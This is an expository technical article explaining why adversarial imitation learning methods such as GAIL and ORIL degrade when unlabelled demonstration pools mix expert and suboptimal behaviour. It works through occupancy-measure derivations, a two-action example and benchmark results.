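# Why adversarial imitation learning degrades when unlabelled data mixes expert and suboptimal behaviour

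## Learning from expert demonstrations and unlabelled data of mixed quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person steering a robot by remote control, a hand-written controller or another trained program. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward, which is a number that measures, at every step, how well the task is going. Engineers use imitation learning when they have demonstrations but cannot easily define a reward, or when learning by trial and error would be unsafe. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists grasping, walking and navigation among the uses in robotics, and names driving from camera images as one of the earliest.

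Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour, and uses its output to improve the learner. In GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a 2016 method, the other behaviour comes from the learner's own attempts. Many later methods take it from previously collected data instead. This data is unlabelled and usually contains some good behaviour and a lot of poor behaviour, so a classifier that treats all of it as poor, or all of it as good, is trained on some wrong labels.

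### States, actions and occupancy measures

Suppose a robot arm has to stack one block on another. The state describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles and the positions of the blocks. An action is a command, such as a torque on each joint. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and a transition is a single step of that attempt, made up of a state, an action and the next state. If the arm receives a reward of 1 for each step the upper block stays in place, its return is the sum of those rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

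The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

For the arm, one entry in the occupancy measure might be the share of time it spends with the gripper above the block and closing. Occupancy measures carry the same information as policies. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem that every valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, and that dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s recovers that policy's action probabilities. A measure is valid if the flow into each state equals the flow out of it, since the arm cannot spend time in a position it never moved to. A learner can therefore copy an expert by matching the expert's occupancy measure, d_E.

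Behaviour cloning (BC) is simpler. It fits the policy to predict the demonstrated action in each state by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrations. The arm thus learns to predict the operator's command from the positions of the blocks. BC provides no guidance for states that the operator never reached. A small error can carry the arm into such a state, where another error is more likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that in current systems a low imitation error does not guarantee success if the demonstrations miss the states that the robot meets in use. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* that, with N expert trajectories of H steps each and |S| possible states, the expected shortfall in return is at most of the order of |S|H²/N. Doubling the length of the task can therefore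 call for four times as many demonstrations.

The classifier in adversarial methods is called the discriminator. It takes a state and an action and outputs a number c between 0 and 1, which is higher for pairs that look more like the expert's. Suppose it compares expert data, whose occupancy measure is d_E, with a pool whose occupancy measure is d_U, giving both equal weight. With unlimited data, the best possible output is d_E/(d_E + d_U), so c/(1 − c) equals the density ratio d_E/d_U. If closing the gripper above the block is five times as common in the expert data as in the pool, the ratio for that pair is 5. Training one classifier therefore avoids estimating two complicated distributions separately.

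### Small expert sets and large pools

Good demonstrations are expensive to collect. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car company, which may have a modest amount of data from experienced drivers but can collect far more from ordinary drivers of all skill levels. Li and colleagues add that in healthcare and industrial control, asking the expert for more examples is expensive and often impossible. According to the abstract of *DemoDICE*, the few demonstrations that exist also cover only a small fraction of the states and actions, and methods that rely on them alone become unstable.

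Pools of unlabelled data grow with almost no effort. A laboratory robot produces logs of human operators, scripted routines and earlier learning programs, which Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) propose to reuse in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. The pool stays unlabelled because a human expert would have to watch the demonstrations to grade them, as *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out, and reusing the logs was meant to avoid that effort. Most work on such pools is also offline, meaning that the program learns only from stored data and never tries anything out in the environment.

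The data come in two layouts, which pose different problems.

- **(a) A clean expert set plus a pool.** The researcher has a small set, D_E, of transitions known to come from the expert, and a larger pool, D_U, of unknown quality. Some of the pool is expert behaviour too, but nothing marks it.
- **(b) One pool with no clean expert set.** Every demonstration arrives under the same heading, often "expert", and only some of them deserve it.

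Layout (b) has the longer history in adversarial imitation. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) observed that demonstrations are often imperfect because optimal ones are costly to collect, and had people attach confidence scores to a small portion of them. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the scores and assumed only that an unknown fraction of the demonstrations is optimal. More recently, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, study many demonstrators of different and unknown skill, and warn that treating them all as experts can make a system behave unsafely.

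One formula describes the pool in both layouts. Write κ for the expert share, the fraction of the pool that comes from expert behaviour, and d_S for the occupancy measure of the suboptimal behaviour. Then

d_U = κ d_E + (1 − κ) d_S

In practice, κ is usually unknown. Some methods for layout (a) also require the pool to contain every state-action pair the expert visits, a condition called coverage. A pool of logs in which no arm ever lifts a block does not meet this condition, however many logs it holds.

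### An example with two actions

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has one state and two actions, good and bad. The arm stands over a block and can grip it squarely or by the corner. The expert chooses the good grip with probability 0.95 and the bad one with probability 0.05. The suboptimal demonstrator does the reverse. The expert share κ is 1/6, so the pool contains

- good: 1/6 × 0.95 + 5/6 × 0.05 = 0.20
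- bad: 1/6 × 0.05 + 5/6 × 0.95 = 0.80

In a pool of 600 transitions, the counts are whole numbers:

| Source | Good action | Bad action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Suboptimal demonstrator | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Pool | 120 | 480 | 600 |

With only one state, these frequencies are also the occupancy measures. The density ratio d_E/d_U is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 for the good action and 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 for the bad one. Against the suboptimal demonstrator alone, the ratio for the good action would be 0.95/0.05 = 19. The expert data in the pool bring the two actions' ratios closer together, but the good action still has the higher ratio.

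The table also distinguishes whether a transition is good from whether it came from the expert. Of the expert's 100 transitions, 5 are bad, and 25 of the 120 good transitions did not come from the expert. Those 25 are as useful as the other 95 to a robot learning the right grip.

Without the clean set D_E, the same pool is ambiguous. It holds four bad grips for every good one, and a learner can't tell from those counts that the rarer grip is the right one. Many methods for layout (b) resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most of the behaviour is good, which is false here. Pan and colleagues instead ask an expert about a few samples.

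### Three sources of error

A learner that treats the whole pool as expert data and clones it chooses the good action 20% of the time. If the good action earns 1 and the bad action earns 0, the learner's average reward is 0.20, compared with 0.95 for the expert.

A learner that treats the whole unlabelled pool as bad behaviour learns to avoid the 120 good transitions as well as the 480 bad ones. Those 120 are false negatives because they are of expert quality but training counts them as non-expert.

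A small expert set can miss rare actions. If D_E holds only ten transitions, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the bad action never appears in it, and the estimated density ratio for that action is then zero instead of 0.0625. This does no harm here, but the same error can eliminate a rare action that a task depends on. The problem gets worse when the pool is far larger than the expert set. In that case, according to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), the discriminator tends to draw its boundary in the wrong place.

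What sets the third error apart is that more data cure it. Researchers speak of the population level for what a method would learn from unlimited data with perfect optimisation, and the first two errors can persist even there. Li and colleagues prove as much for BC on all the data at once, expert and suboptimal together. Because this form of BC ignores where each trajectory came from, the expert's fraction of the data plays the role of κ. Up to a constant, the shortfall in return is at most

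(1 − κ)(V_E − V_S) + |S|H² log N / N

where V_E and V_S are the expected returns of the expert and the suboptimal demonstrator, and N is now the total number of trajectories. The second term shrinks as N grows. The first does not contain N at all, and Li and colleagues construct a task in which a gap of that size is unavoidable. Their theorem assumes an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, but the first term fits the two-action example anyway: 5/6 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.75, exactly the distance from 0.95 down to 0.20.

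Poor data do harm when good and bad actions appear in the same state. Li and colleagues also show that if the suboptimal demonstrator never enters the states that the expert visits, cloning all the data has the same guarantee as cloning the expert data alone.

The three errors can make one another worse. Żołna and colleagues observe that a discriminator trained on a handful of expert states can score perfectly by memorising them and giving 0 to everything else, so a shortage of samples produces false negatives. More expert data would remove these, but would not help a method that treats the whole pool as non-expert by design.

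### What "reward-free" means

One way to use mixed data is to learn a reward from it, attach that reward to every stored transition, and then run reinforcement learning on the result. Żołna and colleagues do this with ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning). In *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) instead describe their aim as learning "without additional steps of reward learning and offline RL training". Here, a reward-free method is one that fits no explicit reward function for a separate step to maximise. The true reward is missing in both approaches.

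The term "reward-free" is loose. ValueDICE (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2020) fits no explicit reward, but it is adversarial. Xu and colleagues class it with the methods that match the expert's distribution implicitly, by searching for the equilibrium of a game between policy and critic. Other methods fall in between. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods that match occupancy measures contain a pseudo-reward, the logarithm of a density ratio estimated by a discriminator. Being reward-free in name therefore does not protect a method from mixed data, and its robustness depends on how it uses the pool.

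### How benchmarks build mixed data

To measure these effects, researchers need unlabelled data whose composition is known to them but hidden from the learner. Most start from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for simulated robots. These include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a hand with 24 degrees of freedom that hammers nails and opens doors, and an arm in a kitchen. Fu and colleagues chose simulation because estimates of a new policy's quality from logged data alone were too unreliable, and running the policy on real machines is hard to standardise. A typical dataset holds a million steps. For the walking robots, "random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early, and "medium-expert" data mix expert and suboptimal behaviour in equal parts.

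Imitation benchmarks recombine these files. Yu and colleagues take one expert trajectory as D_E and build the pool with expert-to-random ratios of about 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The expert shares are therefore 0.17, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.05, and the first matches the κ = 1/6 of the two-action example. Sikchi and colleagues also use a single expert demonstration, and add 200 or 30 more to a million random or medium transitions. If each demonstration runs for 1,000 steps, κ is 1/6 with 200 added demonstrations and about 0.03 with 30. Earlier tests were much milder. Yu and colleagues note that even the most imperfect pools in the DemoDICE experiments could hold more than ten expert transitions for every random one, which puts κ above 0.9. Because κ varies so much between experiments, a good score on mixed data is hard to interpret without knowing it.

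Żołna and colleagues split their data by outcome instead. From existing logs of simulated control tasks, they counted the 20% of episodes with the highest return as good and moved each of these into D_E with a probability of one in ten. The rest stayed in the pool, where good episodes made up roughly 18%. The expert set held one episode out of 200 for a swimming fish and three out of 300 for a running cheetah. They used the true rewards only to make this split, then discarded them. In the D4RL mixtures, the reward was used earlier, to train the policies that produced the data. In both cases, the learner has no access to the reward, which is used again only to score the finished policy. On the usual scale, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of a reference expert.

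The expert performance that defines a score of 100 can change between datasets. D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, but its original files depend on software that nobody maintains any more. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) have regenerated many of its tasks and published new datasets for the walking robots. The experts in the new datasets are stronger, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d, so a score of 100 on the new data requires better performance than a score of 100 in papers from 2020 to 2024. Tests outside the simulator remain uncommon, although *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* includes a real-world maritime navigation task.

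## GAIL: copying a demonstration set that contains poor demonstrations

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which first searches for a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) under which the expert does better than any other policy, then trains a policy on that cost by reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that these two steps together bring the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's. A penalty on the cost function determines how to measure closeness. With no penalty, the learner must match the recorded data exactly, which is useless with a finite sample because most state-action pairs never appear in it and the learner would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns closeness into a classification problem.

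### The objective and the training loop

With c(s, a) again standing for the discriminator's output, GAIL's objective is

min_π max_c E_{d_E}[log c(s, a)] + E_{d_π}[log(1 − c(s, a))] − λH(π)

The discriminator maximises this expression by giving high outputs to the expert's pairs and low outputs to the learner's. The policy minimises it by moving towards pairs with high outputs. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and λ is the weight on that entropy. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one, and it is also zero in the analysis below. As Santana notes, their formula reverses the labels, with high outputs for the learner, but this makes no substantive difference.

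Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it separates these recordings from the expert data better.
3. Use −log(1 − c) as a reward and improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far the policy can move in one step.

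For a fixed policy, the best discriminator outputs d_E/(d_E + d_π). Substituting this into the objective gives 2·JS(d_E, d_π) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes GAIL in these terms. With unlimited data, the only optimum is therefore d_π = d_E, where the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair and the reward no longer favours any action.

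GAIL works well on clean data. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, and on the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%. However, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL may need up to 25 million steps of its own in the environment, even though it may need only 200 expert transitions. GAIL is therefore not an offline method, although many offline methods use its discriminator.

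### What GAIL copies when the expert set is a mixture

Suppose the data arrive in layout (b), as one pool with no clean expert set, and an engineer gives all of it to GAIL as expert data. The objective knows the expert only through that data, so d_U takes the place of d_E everywhere. The divergence reaches zero at

d_π = κ d_E + (1 − κ) d_S

provided that some policy can produce this mixture. One can. In symbols, the flow condition for a valid occupancy measure is, for every state s,

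Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where p_0 is the distribution of starting states and P gives the probability of moving from one state to another. These flow constraints are linear in d. Multiply the expert's equation by κ and the suboptimal demonstrator's by 1 − κ, then add them. The result is the same equation for the mixture, since the two weights sum to 1 and leave the starting term unchanged. Exactly one policy has this occupancy measure:

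π_U(a|s) = [κ d_E(s) π_E(a|s) + (1 − κ) d_S(s) π_S(a|s)] / [κ d_E(s) + (1 − κ) d_S(s)]

Here d_E(s) and d_S(s) are the shares of time that the two demonstrators spend in state s. The learner copies the expert in states that only the expert visits. In states that both visit, it blends their behaviour, giving more weight to whoever visits more often.

The return of a policy is also linear in its occupancy measure, because it equals Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a) divided by 1 − γ. The learner therefore earns the demonstrators' average:

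V(π_U) = κ V_E + (1 − κ) V_S

With an expert share of κ = 0.2, an expert return of 3,000 and a suboptimal return of 500, this comes to 600 + 400 = 1,000. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions would leave it at 1,000. Reaching 2,700, or 90% of the expert's return, would require an expert share of 0.88.

GAIL can make a good policy worse. In the two-action example, the pool holds 20% good grips and 80% bad ones. If the learner starts out acting like the expert and chooses the good grip 95% of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95) = 0.17 for the good grip and 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05) = 0.94 for the bad one. The rewards are 0.19 and 2.83, so reinforcement learning pushes the arm towards the bad grip until it chooses the good one only 20% of the time.

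The average-return result holds if one demonstrator performs each trajectory from start to finish. A policy that chose between the two demonstrators afresh at every step would have a different occupancy measure. With κ = 0.2, it would follow the expert for ten steps in a row only about once in ten million attempts. Pan and colleagues likewise use their mixture to describe where the samples came from, not as a policy that anyone executes.

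Behaviour cloning has the same target as GAIL. With unlimited data, it learns to take each action with probability π_U(a|s), the action's share of the pool's actions in that state, so it also ends with the occupancy measure d_U and a return of 1,000. Treating poor data as expert data is therefore a problem for both methods. They differ when samples are few, because only GAIL can practise in states that the demonstrations miss.

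### GAIL on all the demonstrations and on the good ones alone

Pan and colleagues directly measured how much suboptimal demonstrations hurt GAIL. For each of four simulated robots, they trained a policy on the true reward, used the final version as the optimal demonstrator and an early version as the suboptimal one, and mixed their state-action pairs. Each pool held 30,000 pairs attributed to six demonstrators of varying skill. The expert share averaged 50% in one test and 10% in the other. They compared GAIL trained on the whole pool with GAIL trained on only the optimal pairs, which can't be identified without the hidden labels. The scores are raw returns averaged over five runs.

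| Robot | κ | Suboptimal demonstrator | Demonstrators' average | GAIL, all data | BC, all data | GAIL, optimal subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.5 | 1,266 | 4,016 | 1,387 | 1,342 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 4,030 | 9,989 | 3,036 | 2,318 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.5 | 42 | 191 | 77 | 21 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 554 | 3,097 | 949 | 308 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 1,266 | 1,816 | 1,440 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
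| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 4,030 | 5,222 | 3,163 | 3,754 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.1 | 42 | 71 | 37 | 28 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 554 | 1,063 | 738 | 437 | 3,533 |

At κ = 0.1, the optimal subset holds about 3,000 pairs, a tenth of the pool. GAIL scored three to seven times as high when trained on that subset as when trained on the whole pool, so the other 27,000 pairs lowered its score.

The average-return result assumes perfect optimisation. It predicts that poor demonstrations will lower the return, but real training can lower it much further. Both GAIL and cloning fell below the demonstrators' average in all eight cases, and in three of them GAIL did worse than the suboptimal demonstrator. Mixing does not explain all of this, because even on the optimal subset at κ = 0.5, GAIL reached only 58% to 86% of the optimal demonstrator's return. But on the whole pool at κ = 0.5 it reached only 30%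 to 40% of the demonstrators' average, and raising the expert share from 0.1 to 0.5 brought no gain on Ant or HalfCheetah. One likely reason is that learned policies for such robots usually spread their actions around a single value. Where the two demonstrators act differently in the same state, that value can fall between them, on an action that neither would take.

### Repairs that use confidence scores

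The simplest repair is to find out which demonstrations are good. Wu and colleagues asked for a confidence score r(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the optimal policy. They argue that such scores can be cheaper than optimal demonstrations, since a basketball fan can judge a play without being able to perform it. By Bayes' rule,

d_E(s, a) = r(s, a) d_U(s, a) / κ

so giving each demonstrated pair the weight r/κ turns the mixture back into expert data. In the two-action pool, 95 of the 120 good grips and 5 of the 480 bad ones came from the expert. The scores are 0.79 and 0.01, and dividing them by κ = 1/6 gives weights of 4.75 and 0.0625. These are the density ratios d_E/d_U, and with them the good grip's share rises from 0.20 to 0.95. The mean of the scores serves as an estimate of κ, so nobody has to know it in advance.

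Wu and colleagues built two methods on this identity for pools in which people have scored only a small part of the data. The first is 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning). It trains a classifier on the scored and unscored pairs, uses it to predict the missing scores, and then runs GAIL with weights based on the scores. Any mistake in the predicted scores carries over into the GAIL training.

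IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstration and confidence) avoids predicting scores. It leaves the mixture in the expert slot and adds suboptimal data to the learner's side, so that the discriminator compares

κ d_E + (1 − κ) d_S with κ d_π + (1 − κ) d_S

The two are equal only if d_π = d_E. The method obtains the suboptimal part by weighting each scored pair by 1 − r. However, the learner makes up only a fraction κ of its side of the comparison, so when κ is small, its behaviour hardly affects the result and the reward becomes almost constant. Wu and colleagues therefore raised the learner's fraction to at least a threshold τ, which they set to 0.7. This brings back part of the original error. Solving for the new optimum gives a learner with an expert share of κ/τ. In their experiments, where κ was about 0.33, that share is 0.48 instead of 1. They acknowledge that the threshold biases the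 objective, but report that IC-GAIL still came close to the optimal policy on four of five tasks.

Those experiments used equal numbers of pairs from one optimal policy and two partly trained ones. The datasets were small, from 20 pairs for Hopper to 2,500 for HalfCheetah, and a fifth of each had scores. Both methods beat plain GAIL on the same data by a wide margin, and IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL. The scores themselves helped, since GAIL trained on only the scored fifth did better with weights than without them on every task. The weighted version still reached only about 0.2 on Walker2d, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the optimal one, so the unscored pairs also contributed. Adding random noise to the scores on Ant did little harm. However, the scores came from a classifier trained in advance on the demonstrations, and human judges may err in more systematic ways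 than random noise does.

### Repairs without scores

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, tried to obtain the weights from GAIL itself. Their method, WGAIL (weighted GAIL), starts with a weight of 1 for every demonstration and later updates it to

w(s, a) = [ c/(1 − c) · π(a|s) ]^{1/(β+1)}

where β is a constant. A demonstrated pair thus counts for more if the discriminator finds it expert-like and the current policy would also choose it. The derivation begins from a sensible aim, to give more weight to actions with a higher advantage, meaning actions that lead to a better return than the demonstrators' average from the same state. The advantage is unknown, so the method makes two assumptions. One is that the discriminator is close to its optimum. Wang and colleagues expect this early in training, when the discriminator easily outperforms the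 policy, and stop updating the weights after that. The other is that the logarithm of an action's frequency in the demonstrations can stand in for its advantage.

This second assumption means that common actions count as good ones. WGAIL's target is therefore a version of the mixture in which frequent actions become more frequent and rare ones rarer. With β = 1, each action's probability becomes proportional to its square. In the two-action pool, 0.20 and 0.80 become 0.04 and 0.64, so after normalisation the good grip falls from 20% to about 6%, which is worse than copying the original mixture. WGAIL may do better in practice because, as Wang and colleagues argue, good demonstrations tend to resemble one another while mistakes vary. If 80% of the grips are bad but in twenty different ways, the good grip is still the most common single action. The method therefore needs either mostly good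 demonstrations or mistakes without a pattern.

Their results are consistent with this. When half the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and half from an early one (κ = 0.5), GAIL's simulated robots travelled 44% of the expert's distance on HalfCheetah and 64% on Ant, while WGAIL's travelled 97% and 102%. WGAIL also gave better demonstrators higher final weights. On HalfCheetah with three demonstrators, these averaged 0.09 for the worst and 1.16 for the best. But both methods performed poorly on Ant when they lowered κ to 0.125, and WGAIL's gains over GAIL on Atari games were mostly minor.

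The same experiments included 2IWIL with crude scores, where each pair's score was the overall quality of the policy that produced it. This version beat WGAIL on Hopper but did no better than plain GAIL on HalfCheetah, so poor scores can cancel most of the benefit of having scores.

WGAIL did much worse in the tests by Pan and colleagues. At κ = 0.5 it beat GAIL on three of the four robots, scoring 1,744 on Ant against GAIL's 1,387, but it never reached the demonstrators' average. At κ = 0.1 its score on Ant fell to 972, below GAIL's 1,440. Pan and colleagues blame the first assumption, because adversarial training is unstable and an early discriminator may be far from its optimum.

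Two years after WGAIL, Wang and colleagues gave up on estimating weights, because the estimates can collapse when most of the data are poor. UID-GAIL (from "unlabelled imperfect demonstrations") supposes instead that a fraction α of the demonstrations resembles the learner's current attempts, and trains the discriminator to favour the rest. Its objective is

min_π max_c min{0, E_{d_U}[log c] − α E_{d_π}[log c]} + α E_{d_π}[log(1 − c)]

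The subtraction removes the learner-like part from the demonstrations, much as positive-unlabelled learning subtracts positives from unlabelled data. Early in training, the learner is poor and resembles the poor demonstrations, so what remains is better than the pool as a whole. Suppose the arm grips well only 5% of the time and α is 0.5. Subtracting half of the two-action pool, with the arm's 5% share of good grips, leaves a remainder with 35% good grips, compared with 20% in the whole pool.

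The advantage disappears as the learner improves. When the arm grips well 20% of the time, the remainder also contains 20% good grips. In general, the best discriminator for this objective outputs 1 − α d_π/d_U, which is the same for every pair once d_π = d_U, so the reward no longer favours any action. With unlimited data, the optimum is therefore still the mixture, as in plain GAIL, and any improvement must come from the path training takes or from stopping early. The analysis by Wang and colleagues also suggests this, since it describes a learner that gradually covers more of the demonstrations. They report that UID works on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Pan and colleagues list UID-GAIL among the methods that do not need good data to dominate, but nothing in its objective identifies the good part. The user must also supply α, which is the share of the pool that the learner currently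 resembles, not the expert share.

### Survival bonuses and step penalties

Kostrikov and colleagues use "reward bias" to mean a different fault of GAIL, which appears even when every demonstration is perfect. The reward −log(1 − c) is never negative, and in a task that ends when the robot succeeds or falls, GAIL implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after the end. The learner can therefore increase its total reward by staying in the task longer.

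They illustrate this with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Another policy moves from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. A discriminator comparing these two routes gives 0.5 for the move from start to middle, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. The corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. GAIL therefore favours the detour, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the move back as non-expert.

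Some implementations instead use log c as the reward, which is never positive, so the learner is penalised at every step and gains by ending the episode early. This suits a task that the robot should finish quickly but fails where the robot should stay upright for as long as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues correct both cases by adding a marker to the state to show when an episode has ended. The discriminator can then learn from the demonstrations whether the expert tends to reach that point, and assign a reward to it. Scoring the demonstrations would not correct this problem with the reward, and the marker would not help when too few of the demonstrations come from an expert.

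The sign of the reward complicates experiments on mixed data. In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a reward that is always positive trains the robot to stay upright whatever the demonstrations contain. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to attribute a good score to GAIL's learned reward.

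## ORIL: a learned reward that treats unlabelled data as non-expert

GAIL trains its discriminator on new attempts by the learner, so it cannot run on stored data alone. ORIL, which Żołna and colleagues published in 2020, replaces those attempts with a fixed pool of logs. In its simplest form, it trains a classifier as if everything in the pool were non-expert. The full method adds corrections for the false negatives this creates.

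### From stored data to a policy

ORIL begins with a reward model R(s), a neural network that takes a state (joint angles or a camera image) and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its loss is GAIL's, with the pool in the learner's place:

L(R) = E_{d_E}[−log R(s)] + E_{d_U}[−log(1 − R(s))]

Minimising this loss raises R on expert states and lowers it on pool states. The model does not take actions as input.

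Next, the reward model labels every transition in the expert set and the pool with a reward, which is the value of R at the state where the transition ends. An action therefore gets a high reward if it leads to a state typical of the expert, no matter who took the action.

The last step is offline reinforcement learning on the annotated data. Żołna and colleagues use critic-regularised regression (CRR), which trains a policy together with a critic. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that follows action a in state s. The policy minimises

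E[−log π(a|s) · 1{Q(s, a) > Q(s, a′)}]

where a is the recorded action, a′ is an action sampled from the current policy, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is behaviour cloning with a filter, because the policy copies a recorded action only if the critic rates it above the policy's own choice. If a log shows the arm gripping a block by its corner and dropping it, the states that follow earn little reward and the filter removes the grip. If a clumsy operator finds a good grip, the filter can keep it.

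The filter also limits the policy to recorded actions. When Żołna and colleagues trained a version of GAIL on the same stored data using D4PG, an actor-critic algorithm without this limit, its returns were close to zero. A likely reason is that the policy drifted to actions that appear nowhere in the data, where nothing corrects the critic's estimates.

### How hidden expert data change the reward

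Suppose the reward model has unlimited data. Its best output is then d_E/(d_E + d_U), where d_E and d_U now count visits to states. Substituting the formula for the pool and dividing through by d_E gives the odds:

R/(1 − R) = d_E/d_U = 1/(κ + (1 − κ)·d_S/d_E)

These odds depend on the state only through d_S/d_E, the ratio of how often the suboptimal demonstrator visits it to how often the expert does. As that ratio grows from zero, the odds fall steadily from 1/κ towards zero. The expert data in the pool therefore cap the odds, but of any two states, the one with the lower ratio still gets the higher reward, as it would if the pool held only suboptimal data.

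If each grip in the two-action example leads to its own state, a state-only model can distinguish them. With κ = 1/6, the odds cannot exceed 6. The odds are 4.75 for the good grip and 0.0625 for the bad one, giving rewards of 0.83 and 0.06. A classifier trained against the suboptimal demonstrator alone would output 0.95 and 0.05. Even if 90% of the pool came from the expert, the good grip would still receive a higher reward than the bad one, at 0.52 versus 0.26.

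Compressing the rewards can still do some harm. A policy maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, and compressing the top of the scale can change which of two long routes has the larger sum. With finite data, noise can also obscure the smaller differences between rewards more easily. But at the population level, the mislabelled expert data cannot by themselves cause a bad state to get a higher reward than a good one.

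### Memorising a small expert set

False negatives are a serious problem when the expert set is small enough for the reward model to memorise. Camera images are easy to memorise because no two are exactly alike. The model then gives expert-quality states in the unlabelled pool the same reward as failures, whereas with unlimited data it would rank them higher.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, observed this in GAIL. They trained a simulated robot arm to lift a banana-shaped object, using a discriminator that took only images as input, and they kept some expert demonstrations out of the discriminator's training set. The discriminator classified its training demonstrations as expert throughout training, but its scores for the held-out demonstrations, which came from the same expert, fell as the learner improved.

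Their explanation is that the learner's attempts are poor at first, so labelling them negative is nearly correct. Once it starts to succeed, its successes look like the expert's, and the discriminator can separate the two sources only by details unrelated to the task, such as lighting. ORIL has the same problem from the start, since some episodes in its unlabelled pool are already successful.

Żołna and colleagues take two general precautions. They randomly distort the images while training the reward model, which makes individual images harder to memorise. They also split the pool in half, train the reward model on only one half, and use it to annotate both. Training never pushes the scores of expert-quality states in the other half towards zero, so those scores depend on how well the model generalises.

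### A reward for differing from the pool

ORIL has a second bias, which would remain even with a perfect classifier. GAIL's reward becomes the same for every state once the learner matches the expert. ORIL compares the expert with a fixed pool of unlabelled data, so even then its reward is higher in some states than in others.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a reward equal to the logarithm of the density ratio, log(d_E/d_U), which several later offline methods use. Write KL(p‖q) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by d_π inside the logarithm gives

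E_{d_π}[log(d_E/d_U)] = E_{d_π}[log(d_E/d_π)] + E_{d_π}[log(d_π/d_U)]
= −KL(d_π‖d_E) + KL(d_π‖d_U)

The −KL(d_π‖d_E) term encourages imitation because it is highest when the learner matches the expert. The other term rewards the learner for behaving differently from the unlabelled pool. Because the pool includes expert behaviour, this term also rewards moving away from some of what the expert does.

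Suppose an expert grips a block from the left half the time and from the right half the time, because both work. In the pool, 70% of the grips are from the left and 30% from the right. The log-ratio rewards are log(0.5/0.7) = −0.34 for the left and log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 for the right. A learner that copies the expert exactly gets an average reward of 0.09, while one that always grips from the right gets 0.51. In the identity, this 0.51 is 1.20 for differing from the pool minus 0.69 for differing from the expert.

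In this example the learner loses only variety, since both grips work. The loss would matter if the expert switched grips for a reason, such as to avoid an obstacle that the state does not record. The bias does least harm when almost all the unlabelled data is bad, because the learner should then move away from it. DemoDICE and related methods remove the incentive to move away from the unlabelled data by subtracting a KL(d_π‖d_U) term from the objective.

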